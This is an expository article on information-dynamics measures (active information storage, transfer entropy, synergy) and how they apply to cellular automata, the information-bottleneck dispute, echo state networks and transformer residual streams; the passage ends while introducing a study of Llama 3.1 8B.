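# Locating storage and computation in neural networks with information theory

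## Storage, transfer and modification as the parts of a computation

The information dynamics framework describes computation as the storage, transfer and modification of information. Each has its own measure, in bits, computed from the states of a system's components over time. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) introduced the framework in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* and tested it on cellular automata (rows of simple cells that all update at the same time). Researchers have since applied it to swarms, recordings of brain activity and artificial neural networks.

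An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are correct. Nobody decides what each part of the network does, but an experimenter can record every internal value (activation) while it runs. Researchers hope to use these recordings alone to find which parts store information and which parts modify it. For example, a network that must name a sentence's subject ten words after reading it has to store that noun somewhere, and a network that adds two digits has to bring them together at some point.

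A high value of one of these measures at some location may not mean that storage or computation happens there. Cellular automata are a sensible first test, because people had already worked out by eye where each should happen.

### The basic quantities

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

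Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. If X is a fair coin flip and Y is a perfect copy of it, the mutual information is 1 bit. It falls to 0.53 bits if the copy is wrong one time in ten. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable influenced the other.

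Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information Y gives about X when Z is already known. It can be larger or smaller than the information Y gives alone. Suppose Y and Z are independent fair coin flips and X is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 exactly when they differ. Then Y alone gives 0 bits about X, but it gives 1 bit once Z is known. If instead X is a fair coin flip and Y and Z are both copies of it, Y alone gives 1 bit, but it gives 0 bits once Z is known. These effects matter in what follows because the standard measure of transfer is a conditional mutual information.

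All of these are averages over many observations. Each has a local, or pointwise, version that gives the value for a single observation:

- Local entropy is h(x) = −log₂ p(x). For the biased coin, heads carries 0.15 bits and the rarer tails 3.32.
- Local mutual information is i(x;y) = log₂ [p(x|y) / p(x)]. For the copy that errs one time in ten, it is +0.85 bits when the copy is right and −2.32 when it is wrong.
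- Local conditional mutual information is i(x;y|z) = log₂ [p(x|y,z) / p(x|z)]. For the XOR coins it is 1 bit on every toss.

The negative value is correct and means that seeing y made x look less likely, but x happened anyway. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) calls such an observation misinformative. The average over all observations is never negative, and for the faulty copy it is 0.53 bits. Robert Fano derived the local forms in 1961 from four postulates that determine them uniquely, up to the base of the logarithm. Each local value is calculated for a single observation, but the probabilities in the formula come from all the data.

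### Where the three-part scheme comes from

At each time step, every cell in a cellular automaton updates its value by the same rule, which uses only the current values of the cell and its neighbours. In an elementary automaton, each cell is 0 or 1 and has one neighbour on each side, so a table with eight entries specifies the rule. There are 256 such rules, each with a number.

Some of these rules, when started from random values, settle into a regular repeating background called a domain. Small patterns called blinkers and gliders appear against this background. Blinkers repeat in place, and gliders repeat as they move sideways. Gliders collide with blinkers and with each other, and the patterns that leave a collision can differ from the ones that entered it.

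The origin of the three-part list is slightly unclear. Wibral and colleagues attribute it to Alan Turing but cite Langton (1990), *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, where Langton draws it from proofs that particular cellular automata can act as general-purpose computers. John von Neumann proved this for an automaton with 29 states per cell, and John Conway for the Game of Life. These proofs construct a computer, or at least all its important parts, from patterns in the automaton. They all require a rule that can preserve a local state for arbitrarily long, carry signals arbitrarily far, and let stored and travelling information meet so that one can alter the other.

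Langton wanted to know which rules meet these conditions. He ordered rules by the share of their table entries that lead to anything other than one chosen resting state. In his one-dimensional examples, activity died out at once when that share was near zero, and the row was essentially random after a single step at 0.75. At around 0.45 to 0.5, the automaton took from about 1,000 to 12,000 steps to settle, and static and moving structures appeared together. Langton proposed that these structures could serve as storage and signals, and that their interactions could modify either. In the Game of Life proof, gliders carry the signals and blinkers hold the stored bits.

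His measurements did not test that identification. He computed the mutual information between cells, averaged over a whole automaton. This average shows that cells are correlated, but not where information moved or in which direction.

### Measuring blinkers, gliders and collisions

Lizier and colleagues instead computed a value for each operation at every cell and time step. They measured storage with active information storage (AIS), the mutual information between a cell's own past and its next state. They measured transfer with transfer entropy (TE), the information a neighbour's past gives about the cell's next state beyond what the cell's own past gives. They ran the elementary rules on 10,000 cells from random starting values, kept 600 time steps, and for most measurements took the previous 16 steps as the cell's past. Since every cell follows the same rule, they could pool all the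 cells when estimating probabilities, which isn't possible in a network whose units all differ.

Their figures for rule 54 show how the measures work. In the regular domain, a cell's past predicts its next value fairly well, and at one such point the local storage is 0.66 bits. Another cell has exactly the same 16-step history, but a right-moving glider is arriving. Its next value follows that history only 25% of the time, compared with 52% of the time overall, so local storage is −1.09 bits. The left-hand neighbour is already part of the glider, and including its value raises the probability of the outcome from 0.25 to 1, which gives a local transfer of 2.02 bits (the published probabilities are rounded). The right-hand neighbour is still in the domain, and including its value instead lowers the probability of the outcome, which gives a local transfer of −0.90 bits.

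Throughout the run, storage is high in domains and blinkers and negative along gliders, while transfer is high along gliders in the direction they move. Lizier and colleagues present this as the first quantitative evidence for what people had long believed from looking at the pictures.

The storage measured for one cell can depend on information physically held in the cells around it. A binary cell on its own cannot sustain a pattern longer than two steps, but the blinkers of rule 54 include a column that repeats every four steps (0-0-0-1), and the domain of rule 110 has a period of seven. In these patterns, a cell gets the rest of the information back from its neighbours, which it influenced earlier.

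Collisions needed another measure, and the evidence for them is weaker than for storage or transfer. The team added the local storage value to the local transfer from each neighbour, considered separately, and called the total the separable information. A negative total means that the sources, taken one at a time, are misleading on balance, and the team took this as a sign that the sources interact. In rule 54, the total is still positive where two gliders first touch, at 2.95 bits (−1.09 from the cell's past and 2.02 from each neighbour). The measure detects the collision one step later, when the terms are −3.00, 0.91 and 0.90 and the total is −1.19.

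Weaker negative values also appeared at every second point along the gliders after they had collided, where no collision is visible. Lizier and colleagues explain these as virtual collisions with gliders that are not there. This may be right, but they say they had not expected the result. The total also counts some information twice, and in a later revision of the paper they concede that it is more a heuristic than a measure. Researchers now usually measure information modification as synergy, the information about a target that is available only from several sources together, as with the XOR coins. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond integrated information*, argue that it is misleading to reduce information dynamics to only storage and transfer, and that most existing methods ignore other modes.

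The most persuasive case is an automaton evolved for a specific task. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues had used simulated evolution to find a rule that decides whether the starting row holds more 1s or more 0s, by turning the whole row into the majority value. The rule succeeds more than 70% of the time, and its method can be traced. Solid regions of 0s or 1s record which value was common locally. Where two such regions meet, a checkerboard pattern may spread at one cell per step, marking the majority as undecided. When the edge of a checkerboard hits a stationary boundary, the region on the far side of the boundary replaces the checkerboard at three cells per step. In line with this account, the local measures found storage in the solid regions and stationary boundaries, transfer along the moving edges, and negative separable information at the collisions. This is decent evidence that the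 measures track something real, but it only compares two descriptions of the same run. It involved no intervention, such as deleting a glider to see whether the automaton's answer changes, and Lizier and colleagues themselves insist that information transfer is distinct from causation.

Averages would have hidden nearly all of this. Rule 110 is the one elementary rule for which there is a proof that it can carry out any computation, and its average transfer entropy between adjacent cells is 0.07 bits. Rule 22, which Stephen Wolfram classed as chaotic, averages 0.19. Anyone ranking rules by the average would take rule 22 for the better communicator, but its local map shows no coherent moving structures, only transfer scattered everywhere. (The local maps may not be the last word either: when Lizier and colleagues plotted storage against transfer point by point, rule 22 showed clustering much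 like that of rules 54 and 110.)

The length of history also matters, because with fewer than four past steps the collisions did not stand out at all, and with fewer than eight some were missing. The open-source toolkit *JIDT* (2014) includes scripts that redraw the main maps.

### The parts of a neural network

In a feedforward network, units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Values pass from the first layer to the last once per input, and nothing carries over to the next input. A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs at the next time step, so its state depends on its earlier states. It is the type of neural network most similar to a cellular automaton, because its units have a history of states over time.

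The transformer is the standard architecture for building large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

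Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks alternate in reading from the stream and writing to it. An attention head copies information between token positions. It computes a vector from the stream at each position it can read, mixes these vectors in proportions that depend on how well each position matches the reading position, and adds the result to the stream at the reading position. A layer contains many heads working in parallel, each on a small slice of the stream (often 64 or 128 dimensions). An MLP block is a small feedforward network that transforms the vector at one token position without using the vectors at other positions. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) make the same contrast between attention heads and MLP blocks.

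The three-part scheme matches this diagram only loosely, if the residual stream is taken as storage, the heads as transfer and the MLP blocks as modification. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel but also liken its dimensions to memory, because what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it by writing the opposite. A head combines inputs as well as moving them, since its mixing proportions depend jointly on the position that reads and the positions it reads from. An MLP block can pass on much of what it receives. The architecture limits what each component can do, but what a component does on actual text has to be measured.

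### Storage in activity and storage in weights

"Storage" in a neural network can mean holding information in the activations while the network runs, or keeping it in the weights after training. The measures above concern only the first. For example, when a language model reads a story whose heroine has an invented name and uses the name correctly a page later, it has held the name from the text in its activations. When the model reads "Barack" and predicts "Obama", it uses an association that was not in the text but was stored in the weights during training. That association is the same for every input and remains when the network is switched off.

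Wibral and colleagues make this distinction for brains, where the counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. They write that active information storage concerns information in neural activity, not in synaptic properties, and they cite David Zipser and colleagues, who in 1993 distinguished active storage in a network's dynamics from passive storage in its synapses. The same division applies to cellular automata. The rule table determines everything that happens, but the storage values for blinkers and domains don't include the table itself. This is because a table entry or a weight that never changes during the run has zero entropy, and a variable with zero entropy has no mutual information with anything.

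## Choosing the units, the time axis and the source of randomness

Measuring information in a cellular automaton requires few choices. The cells are the units, each update is one time step, and the randomness comes from the starting row. A neural network has several candidates for each of these, and the measures can't be calculated until the experimenter chooses among them.

A unit is whatever counts as one component with a past and a next state. It could be one neuron, the output of one attention head, all the activations of a layer together, or a whole agent if several AI systems exchange messages. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) treated each layer as a single variable because they thought interpreting a single neuron was practically meaningless. Mutual information doesn't change under any reversible relabelling, so two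 layers that hold the same information in different arrangements get the same value.

The result can depend on the unit chosen. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and measured the entropy of its activations after sorting them into bins. The entropy of whole layers stayed close to its maximum throughout training, even with only two bins per neuron, while that of most single neurons in the third layer gradually fell.

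The time axis determines which states count as "past" and "next". In a feedforward network, the obvious choice is depth, so layer 3 is the past of layer 4. Each step then happens once per input and has its own weights, so repeated observations of a step have to come from running many inputs.

In a language model, one could instead follow a single layer from token to token, or track the size of each head's output as the model generates text. While the model reads a prompt, the vector at token 8 after layer 5 doesn't depend on the vector at token 7 after layer 5, because the model computes both from the output of layer 4. The two vectors can still share a lot of information, which the measure would count as storage. During generation, later vectors do depend on earlier ones, because the model uses its final vector at each position to choose the next token and then takes that token as input.

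Time can also be measured in training steps. The weights change during training, so they can have entropy across repeated training runs, whereas in a finished network they are fixed and have none. Most studies that plot information against training time instead freeze the network at each step and repeat the same measurement. For agents, the natural step is a turn of the conversation. A turn may contain hundreds of tokens, and anything the agent computes and discards before the turn ends won't show up in the measurement.

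The measures also need something to vary. With fixed weights and a single input, every activation is a fixed number, and all the measures are zero. The variation usually comes from the inputs, and the experimenter decides how much there is. In the story whose heroine has an invented name, the activations can hold up to 3 bits about the name if it is one of eight equally likely ones. If every test story uses the same name, they hold 0 bits about it, although the network handles the story in exactly the same way.

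Language models also generate their own randomness, because they normally sample each new token from a probability distribution. If an experimenter sampled a thousand continuations of a single prompt, the activations over the prompt would be identical every time, so the measured storage there would be zero. Added noise is another source of randomness, and for many networks the measures depend on it entirely.

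### One transformer layer with depth as time

The effect of the unit is easiest to see in a single transformer layer. This is reasoning from the definitions, not an experimental result.

The attention heads act first and draw on the same and earlier token positions. The MLP block then works on each position separately.

Suppose the unit is the whole vector at one position. In the attention step, the vectors at other positions can help predict the new vector beyond what its own past gives, and that counts as transfer. In the MLP step they cannot help, because the old vector completely determines the new one. Transfer is therefore exactly zero, and all the entropy of the new vector counts as storage, whether the MLP block multiplies two numbers or does nothing.

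Now suppose the unit is a single number in the vector (loosely, a neuron). Two of these numbers, A and B, are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a third, C, starts at 0. The MLP block writes the XOR of A and B into C. It can do this with two hidden neurons by computing r(A+B) − 2r(A+B−1), where r(x) = max(0, x). The result is 1 when A and B differ and 0 otherwise.

A and B each store 1 bit. C stores nothing, because its past is constant. As with the XOR coins, A and B predict the new C only when taken together, so its 1 bit is synergy. If the block had copied A into C instead, that bit would be transfer from A. If we treat the whole vector as the unit, we measure 2 bits of storage and nothing else for both blocks.

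Single-neuron values depend on how the network arranges its information. Suppose an earlier layer had kept D, the XOR of A and B, in place of B. The vector would hold the same two bits, since B is the XOR of A and D. But the block would only have to copy D to put the XOR into C, so the bit of synergy would become a bit of transfer. Whole-vector values, by contrast, barely reflect what the MLP block does. Either unit is valid, but the loose match between MLP blocks and modification only works for units smaller than the vector.

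### Infinite and constant information

After training, an ordinary network is deterministic until it samples a token, so the same input always produces the same activations. This makes the mutual information between the input and a layer useless.

If a network has continuous inputs and no noise, the information a neuron's output carries about the input is usually infinite. Suppose an input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs X/2. The first ten binary digits of the output give about ten bits of information about X, the first thousand give about a thousand, and the digits never end. Applying a curved function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, doesn't change this, because the function can be inverted. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*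 that the information is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the network uses tanh, the similar sigmoid function, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values. Their theorem doesn't cover plain ReLU, which replaces every negative value with 0, or step functions, which have only a few possible outputs.

If the inputs come from a finite dataset, the information a layer's activations carry about the input is finite but constant. With N equally likely inputs, it cannot exceed log₂ N bits, and it reaches that limit when no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. Goldfeld and colleagues explain that almost any weights achieve this when the activation function is strictly increasing, because arbitrarily small differences in the activations can encode the input, even if deeper layers have fewer neurons. With 4,096 inputs, the information is therefore 12 bits at every layer, before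 and after training. The tutorial *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this quantity as vacuous.

The other measures have the same problem. After the first layer of a transformer, the vector at a position contains contributions from all the earlier positions. Over a finite set of texts, this vector almost always differs for each distinct text up to that point, so it determines what every earlier position holds. Transfer entropy counts only information that the target's own past doesn't provide, and here that past provides everything the earlier positions could add. The transfer into that position is then exactly zero in every later layer, even though the heads there still copy information between positions.

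Adding noise solves both problems, but the measured information then depends on the noise. If a signal has a normal distribution with variance 1 and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the noisy signal carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits of information about the original. That is 3.33 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.64 bits for σ = 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction in σ adds about 3.32 bits, without limit, even though the network hasn't changed.

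Sorting activations into bins has much the same effect as adding noise to them. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that the standard deviation of the noise plays a similar role to bin width. Both set the distance at which two activations count as different.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, describe three problems that arise when the noise exists only in the analysis and not in the network. A later layer can appear to hold more information about the input than the earlier layer it depends on, which should be impossible. Reversible relabelling changes the measured information, which it otherwise wouldn't. Networks that compute the same function can also get different values because their internal activations differ in scale.

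Adding noise to the network itself avoids the first of these problems, because later layers have to work with the noisy values. Goldfeld and colleagues added it to every hidden neuron, both during and after training. Their MNIST network made about 50 errors without noise, 50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, 51 with 0.1 and 86 with 0.2. These results don't settle which value to use, because going from 0.05 to 0.1 barely changes the number of errors but, by the formula above, reduces the information carried by a signal of variance 1 by almost a full bit.

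Some networks already have suitable noise. Dropout is a common training method that randomly disturbs activations so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. The usual version sets some activations to zero, and a continuous version multiplies activations by random numbers close to 1. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that the continuous version makes the information finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, extending an earlier proof for ReLU. They had to leave dropout on while measuring, although people normally turn it off after training.

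### The information-plane dispute

Researchers argued for years about whether networks discard information as they learn, and much of the argument was about the choice of bins and noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby started it with a 2017 paper based on the information bottleneck. This is the idea that a good internal representation keeps the information in the input that helps predict the correct label and drops the rest. They plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label, on a chart called the information plane, and tracked how the points moved during training.

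Their task had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible patterns, each with a label of 0 or 1. The network used tanh activations, and its layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. To get information values that were finite and could change, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin. They repeated the calculation for 50 random starting points.

Information about the label rose quickly. Then, for most of the training, information about the input slowly fell. They called this fall compression and attributed it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adds randomness by updating the weights from small random batches of examples. They also believed that compression was largely why the networks did not overfit, that is, learn their training examples but do badly on new ones.

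Saxe and colleagues first published their objection in 2018. They reproduced the compression result, then replaced tanh with ReLU. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers, where information about the input only rose. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast under a different estimation method.

They explained it with a model small enough to solve exactly. One normally distributed input goes through one weight and one tanh neuron, and they sort the output into 30 bins. While the weight is small, increasing it spreads the outputs over more bins, and the information rises. When the weight is large, tanh pushes nearly every output close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them land in the two end bins and about 1 bit is left. With ReLU, half the inputs give 0, but the outputs for the other half spread further as the weight grows, so the information keeps rising. Weights generally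 grow during training, so a tanh network would show compression whether or not it was discarding anything.

The bins were the weakest part of the original evidence. When Saxe and colleagues made them narrower near −1 and 1, where tanh outputs cluster, most layers of the same tanh network no longer compressed. They also found comparable compression when they computed each update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness in the updates that was supposed to cause compression. Networks that did not compress could still do well on new examples.

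They did find support for part of the idea. When they built a task in which some inputs were irrelevant, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs. But this happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards, and total information about the input could rise at the same time.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that, during the review of the 2018 paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and offered a ReLU network that did show two phases. Saxe's team tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group used a different estimator and found compression in the ReLU example.

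Goldfeld and colleagues made more progress by asking what the binned numbers measured. They ran the same kind of network with real noise in its neurons, so that the information was finite and could change. The information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable despite the noise.

Their smallest example has one tanh neuron and four equally likely inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. At first the weight is zero and all four outputs coincide. As the weight grows, the outputs spread apart, and then the three from the same class merge again as they reach the lower limit of tanh. Four distinct outputs would carry 2 bits, which falls to 1.5 bits once two have merged and 0.81 once three have. With more noise, the three are never distinguishable, and the information only rises as the two classes separate. Whether compression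 occurs can therefore depend on the noise level.

In the larger network, too, information fell when activations for inputs of the same class drew together. When the team constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, the compression almost vanished, and the network did slightly better on new inputs, at 98% against 97%. In deterministic networks, where the true information cannot fall, the binned entropy still followed the clustering. The earlier studies had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the activations rather than a loss of information.

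This explanation is convincing for a single network during training, but low information doesn't always mean tight clusters. Adilova and colleagues compared about 500 finished models, including transformers, and found that those with tighter clusters tended to have more information about the input. In some training settings the relationship reversed. Part of the reason is that strong noise also lowers the information, without any clustering.

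The twenty entries in Geiger's table of published studies are also mixed: six report compression, five report none, and nine report inconsistent results. He found the evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance on new inputs more convincing than the evidence for one. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) raises a more basic objection. If the input completely determines the label and the network predicts it accurately, every layer must already contain nearly all the information about the label, so different layers can't trade prediction for compression as the theory had proposed.

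Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the matter with networks whose information can be calculated exactly. They used quantisation, which restricts each activation to a small set of values. With 8 bits, a neuron has at most 256 possible outputs. The network rounds its activations whenever it processes an input, including during training, and later layers receive the rounded values, so the analysis doesn't need to add bins or noise. A layer's information about the input equals its entropy, which they could calculate by running all 4,096 patterns.

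Both sides were partly right. The output layer compressed in every network. In tanh networks, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier ones stayed close to their maximum. In ReLU networks trained on the 4,096 patterns, no hidden layer compressed. Lorenzen and colleagues say they had hoped to resolve the controversy but could not, because whether hidden layers compress depends on the architecture. But they showed that the compression originally reported was not purely an effect of binning.

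Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and gave each hidden neuron only two possible values. They trained 375 such networks and measured only layers small enough for a reliable estimate, which for MNIST meant about ten neurons. Most of these layers compressed. In one network, a layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, so it had nearly reduced the images to ten patterns, one per digit. But compression did not reliably indicate accuracy, because the rank correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and the architecture. A layer can lose information because it drops irrelevant details or because it has stopped being useful for the task.

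They also argue that the 8-bit results are unreliable, because a layer of only eight such neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible states, far too many to sample. This objection is fair for MNIST, where the images are a sample of all the digits people might write. It seems wrong for the synthetic task, where the 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs. Nothing needs estimating there, and a value of 12 bits means that the layer maps each pattern to a different state.

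That is also why exact values are of limited use for larger networks. Two 8-bit neurons have 65,536 joint states, more than enough for each of 4,096 inputs to have its own. When Lorenzen and colleagues used wider networks on MNIST, accuracy rose from about 90% to over 95%, but the information was at its maximum in every layer except the last. The residual stream of even a small transformer has hundreds of numbers at each position. With 8-bit activations and the whole vector as the unit, its information about any dataset of realistic size would almost certainly be log₂ N again.

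## Measuring what a component keeps: active information storage

In practice, experimenters calculate active information storage (AIS) from a component's last k states:

AIS = I(last k states; next state)

The strict definition lets k grow without limit, but every measurement uses a finite k. The local value for a single step is log₂ [p(next state | last k states) / p(next state)]. If a component has b possible states, its average AIS lies between 0 and log₂ b bits, but local values can fall outside this range. For example, if a binary component takes the value 1 only one time in sixteen, but always does so after one particular history, each 1 that follows that history has a local storage of 4 bits.

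### Holding a value and changing it regularly

Suppose a bit starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then flips with probability 0.1 at each step. Each value is a copy of the previous one that is wrong one time in ten, so the AIS is 0.531 bits, as for the faulty copy of a coin flip. Earlier values add no information about the next one, so k = 1 is enough.

Now suppose the bit flips at every step. Its current value determines the next one, so the AIS is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary component. But the bit never keeps its value, because each step applies a NOT operation. Similarly, a bit that flips with probability 0.9 has the same AIS as one that flips with probability 0.1. A counter that cycles through eight values has an AIS of 3 bits, though each value lasts only one step.

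AIS therefore measures how predictable a component is from its own past. A component can be predictable because it holds a value or because it transforms that value by a regular rule, so a high AIS doesn't show that the component is passive. Nor does a low AIS show that it is a poor memory, since a register that receives a new random bit at every step has an AIS of 0 even if it holds each bit perfectly until the next one arrives.

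### History length and excess entropy

The choice of k can greatly change the result. For a bit that repeats the sequence 0-0-0-1, like the centre of the blinkers in rule 54, the AIS is only 0.12 bits with one past step, because a 0 can come before either value. It rises to 0.31 bits with two past steps and 0.81 bits with three, because three steps are enough to identify the position in the cycle. As a rule of thumb, Lizier and colleagues recommend a k larger than the period of any regular background.

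Long histories need a lot of data. A binary cell has 65,536 possible histories of 16 steps. The rule 54 measurements had 6 million observations, or about 90 per history, which was possible only because all the cells could be pooled. A neural network unit with ten distinguishable levels would have 10¹⁶ histories of that length, which is why the network studies below use histories of only one or two steps.

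Excess entropy is a related measure that covers the whole future instead of the next state:

Excess entropy = I(entire past; entire future)

In the 0-0-0-1 sequence, the past identifies which of four positions the cycle has reached, and that position determines everything afterwards. The excess entropy is therefore 2 bits, while the AIS is 0.81 bits. For each of the two flipping bits, the two measures are equal (0.531 bits for one and 1 bit for the other), because the past affects the future only through the current value.

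In rule 54, Lizier and colleagues found similar AIS in blinkers and in the regular domain. Local excess entropy was higher in the blinkers, at 5.01 to 5.32 bits at their centre compared with 1.94 to 3.22 bits in the domain. A blinker's past predicts a longer and rarer pattern than the domain's past does, but it gives no more information about the next value.

They still preferred AIS for locating storage because local excess entropy at one moment depends on what happens long afterwards, which blurs events in time. When a glider reaches a cell, AIS turns negative there, but excess entropy can stay positive because one glider sometimes makes another more likely to follow.

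### Components that only seem to remember

The bits above receive no input, but most units in a neural network do, and that input can have regularities of its own. Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013) illustrate the problem with two binary units in *On active information storage in input-driven systems*. A forwarding unit copies its current input and keeps nothing. An XOR unit outputs the XOR of its current input and its last output, so it has to keep one bit. Each unit receives either independent coin flips or a correlated sequence in which each value repeats the previous one with probability 0.7.

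The forwarding unit correctly has an AIS of 0 on coin flips. On the correlated sequence, AIS overstates its storage at 0.12 bits, because the output has the same regularity as the input. AIS understates the XOR unit's storage. It is 0 on coin flips, because a random input makes the next output equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the last output was.

Obst and colleagues write that longer histories would eventually give the right answers, but this seems to be a mistake. Each value in the correlated sequence depends only on the one before it, so the forwarding unit's AIS stays at 0.12 bits however large k is. The XOR unit's AIS on this sequence also reaches 0.12 bits once k is at least 2, because its last two outputs reveal the last input, which helps predict the next one. When the inputs are coin flips, the XOR unit's outputs are also independent coin flips, so its AIS stays at 0. With enough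 history, the two units therefore have the same AIS on both kinds of input, though only one of them has a memory.

Their solution is to condition on the input:

Input-corrected AIS = I(last k states; next state | current input)

Conditioning on the input gives the intuitive answer for both sequences. The forwarding unit gets 0 bits because the input determines the output. The XOR unit gets 1 bit because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the input alone, and the previous output then determines which it is. Conditioning removes information that the past shares with the input. It also adds information that is available only from the past and the input together, so the XOR unit's stored bit would count as synergy.

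The correction depends on identifying the right input. Suppose a unit forwards the correlated sequence one step late because of a delay somewhere upstream. The unit itself keeps nothing, but conditioning on the current input still leaves 0.10 bits of apparent storage. Conditioning on everything the unit receives would fix this, but in a recurrent network those inputs include signals from its neighbours. The correction would then also remove information the unit stores by sending it to its neighbours and getting it back, which Lizier and colleagues deliberately count as storage.

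### Echo state networks at the edge of chaos

An echo state network is a recurrent network with a reservoir of units whose connections to each other are random and fixed. Training changes only the connections from the reservoir to the outputs. Earlier studies had found that such networks often perform best at the edge of chaos, where small disturbances neither die out quickly nor grow. Boedecker, Obst and colleagues (2011), in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos*, tested whether information storage and transfer also peak there.

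They built reservoirs of 150 tanh units and varied the spread of the random weights, repeating each setting 50 times. To locate the edge of chaos, they ran two copies of each network, shifted one unit in one copy by 10⁻¹², and measured how fast the copies drifted apart. This rate, the Lyapunov exponent, is negative if disturbances shrink and positive if they grow. They then recorded 15,000 time steps, calculated each unit's AIS with k = 2, and averaged it over the reservoir.

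AIS was barely measurable when the exponent was below −0.2. It rose sharply around 0, fell sharply between 0 and about 0.05, and then stayed slightly above its level in the stable networks. Average transfer entropy behaved in much the same way.

The inputs were independent random numbers, so correlated input can't explain the peak, but the estimation method might explain part of it. The method treated activations within a radius of 0.2 as equivalent, and Boedecker and colleagues do not mention rescaling them first. In the memory task described below, the input contributed at most 0.1 to any unit, and a rough calculation gives typical activations of about 0.04 in the most stable reservoirs. Without rescaling, nearly all of these activations would count as the same value, and AIS would be close to zero however much information the units retained. Activations grow with the weights, so some of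 the rise in AIS near the edge of chaos may reflect larger activations rather than more storage.

The link between AIS and performance was also mixed. In one task, the network had to reproduce its input from 1 to 300 steps earlier. Its memory capacity, a score summed over all the delays, peaked close to the edge of chaos, as AIS did. In the other task, the network had to imitate a nonlinear system whose output depends on the last 30 inputs. The error was lowest, at 0.41, when the exponent was −0.081, but it was 142 at −0.011, much closer to the storage peak. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

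Boedecker and colleagues suggest that the memory had become too long, so that inputs from more than 30 steps back interfered with the task. They also point out that performance was quite good in stable networks with little measured storage, which suggests that much of the storage they measured was irrelevant to the task. AIS includes all the information in a unit's past that predicts its next state, whether or not the outputs use it.

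### Adding feedback to a feedforward network

A feedforward network carries nothing over from one input to the next, so a unit's AIS across successive inputs should be zero unless there is some regularity in the order of the inputs. Feedback connections could also make it nonzero.

Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, tested this on AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They then added weak feedback connections among layers 2 to 5, choosing pairs of nodes with low transfer entropy from the earlier node to the later one. No feedback weight was larger than the smallest feedforward weight. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.6% without further training. When they shuffled the feedback weights, accuracy fell to 18.3%.

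They report that local AIS was low in the original network and rose strongly with feedback, by different amounts in different layers. An increase is expected, but the evidence is thin because they show it only as colour maps, without summary statistics, and classify each node only as active or inactive. Their published formula also adds the feedback weights to a node's input without multiplying them by the activity of the nodes that send the feedback. As written, the feedback term is a constant offset that carries no information from one image to the next, so the formula is probably incomplete.

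None of the controls tested whether storage was responsible for the better accuracy. Mean transfer entropy also changed, falling from 0.8 to 0.6. The feedback could have helped by strengthening useful pathways while the network processed a single image, as Herzog and colleagues propose.

### Persistence through the layers of a transformer

Treating depth as time gives a different picture of a feedforward network, especially a transformer, where each layer adds its output to the residual stream. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the 4,096 individual numbers, which they call units, in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 32 layers. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded the last token's vector before each attention and MLP step, giving 64 points per passage.

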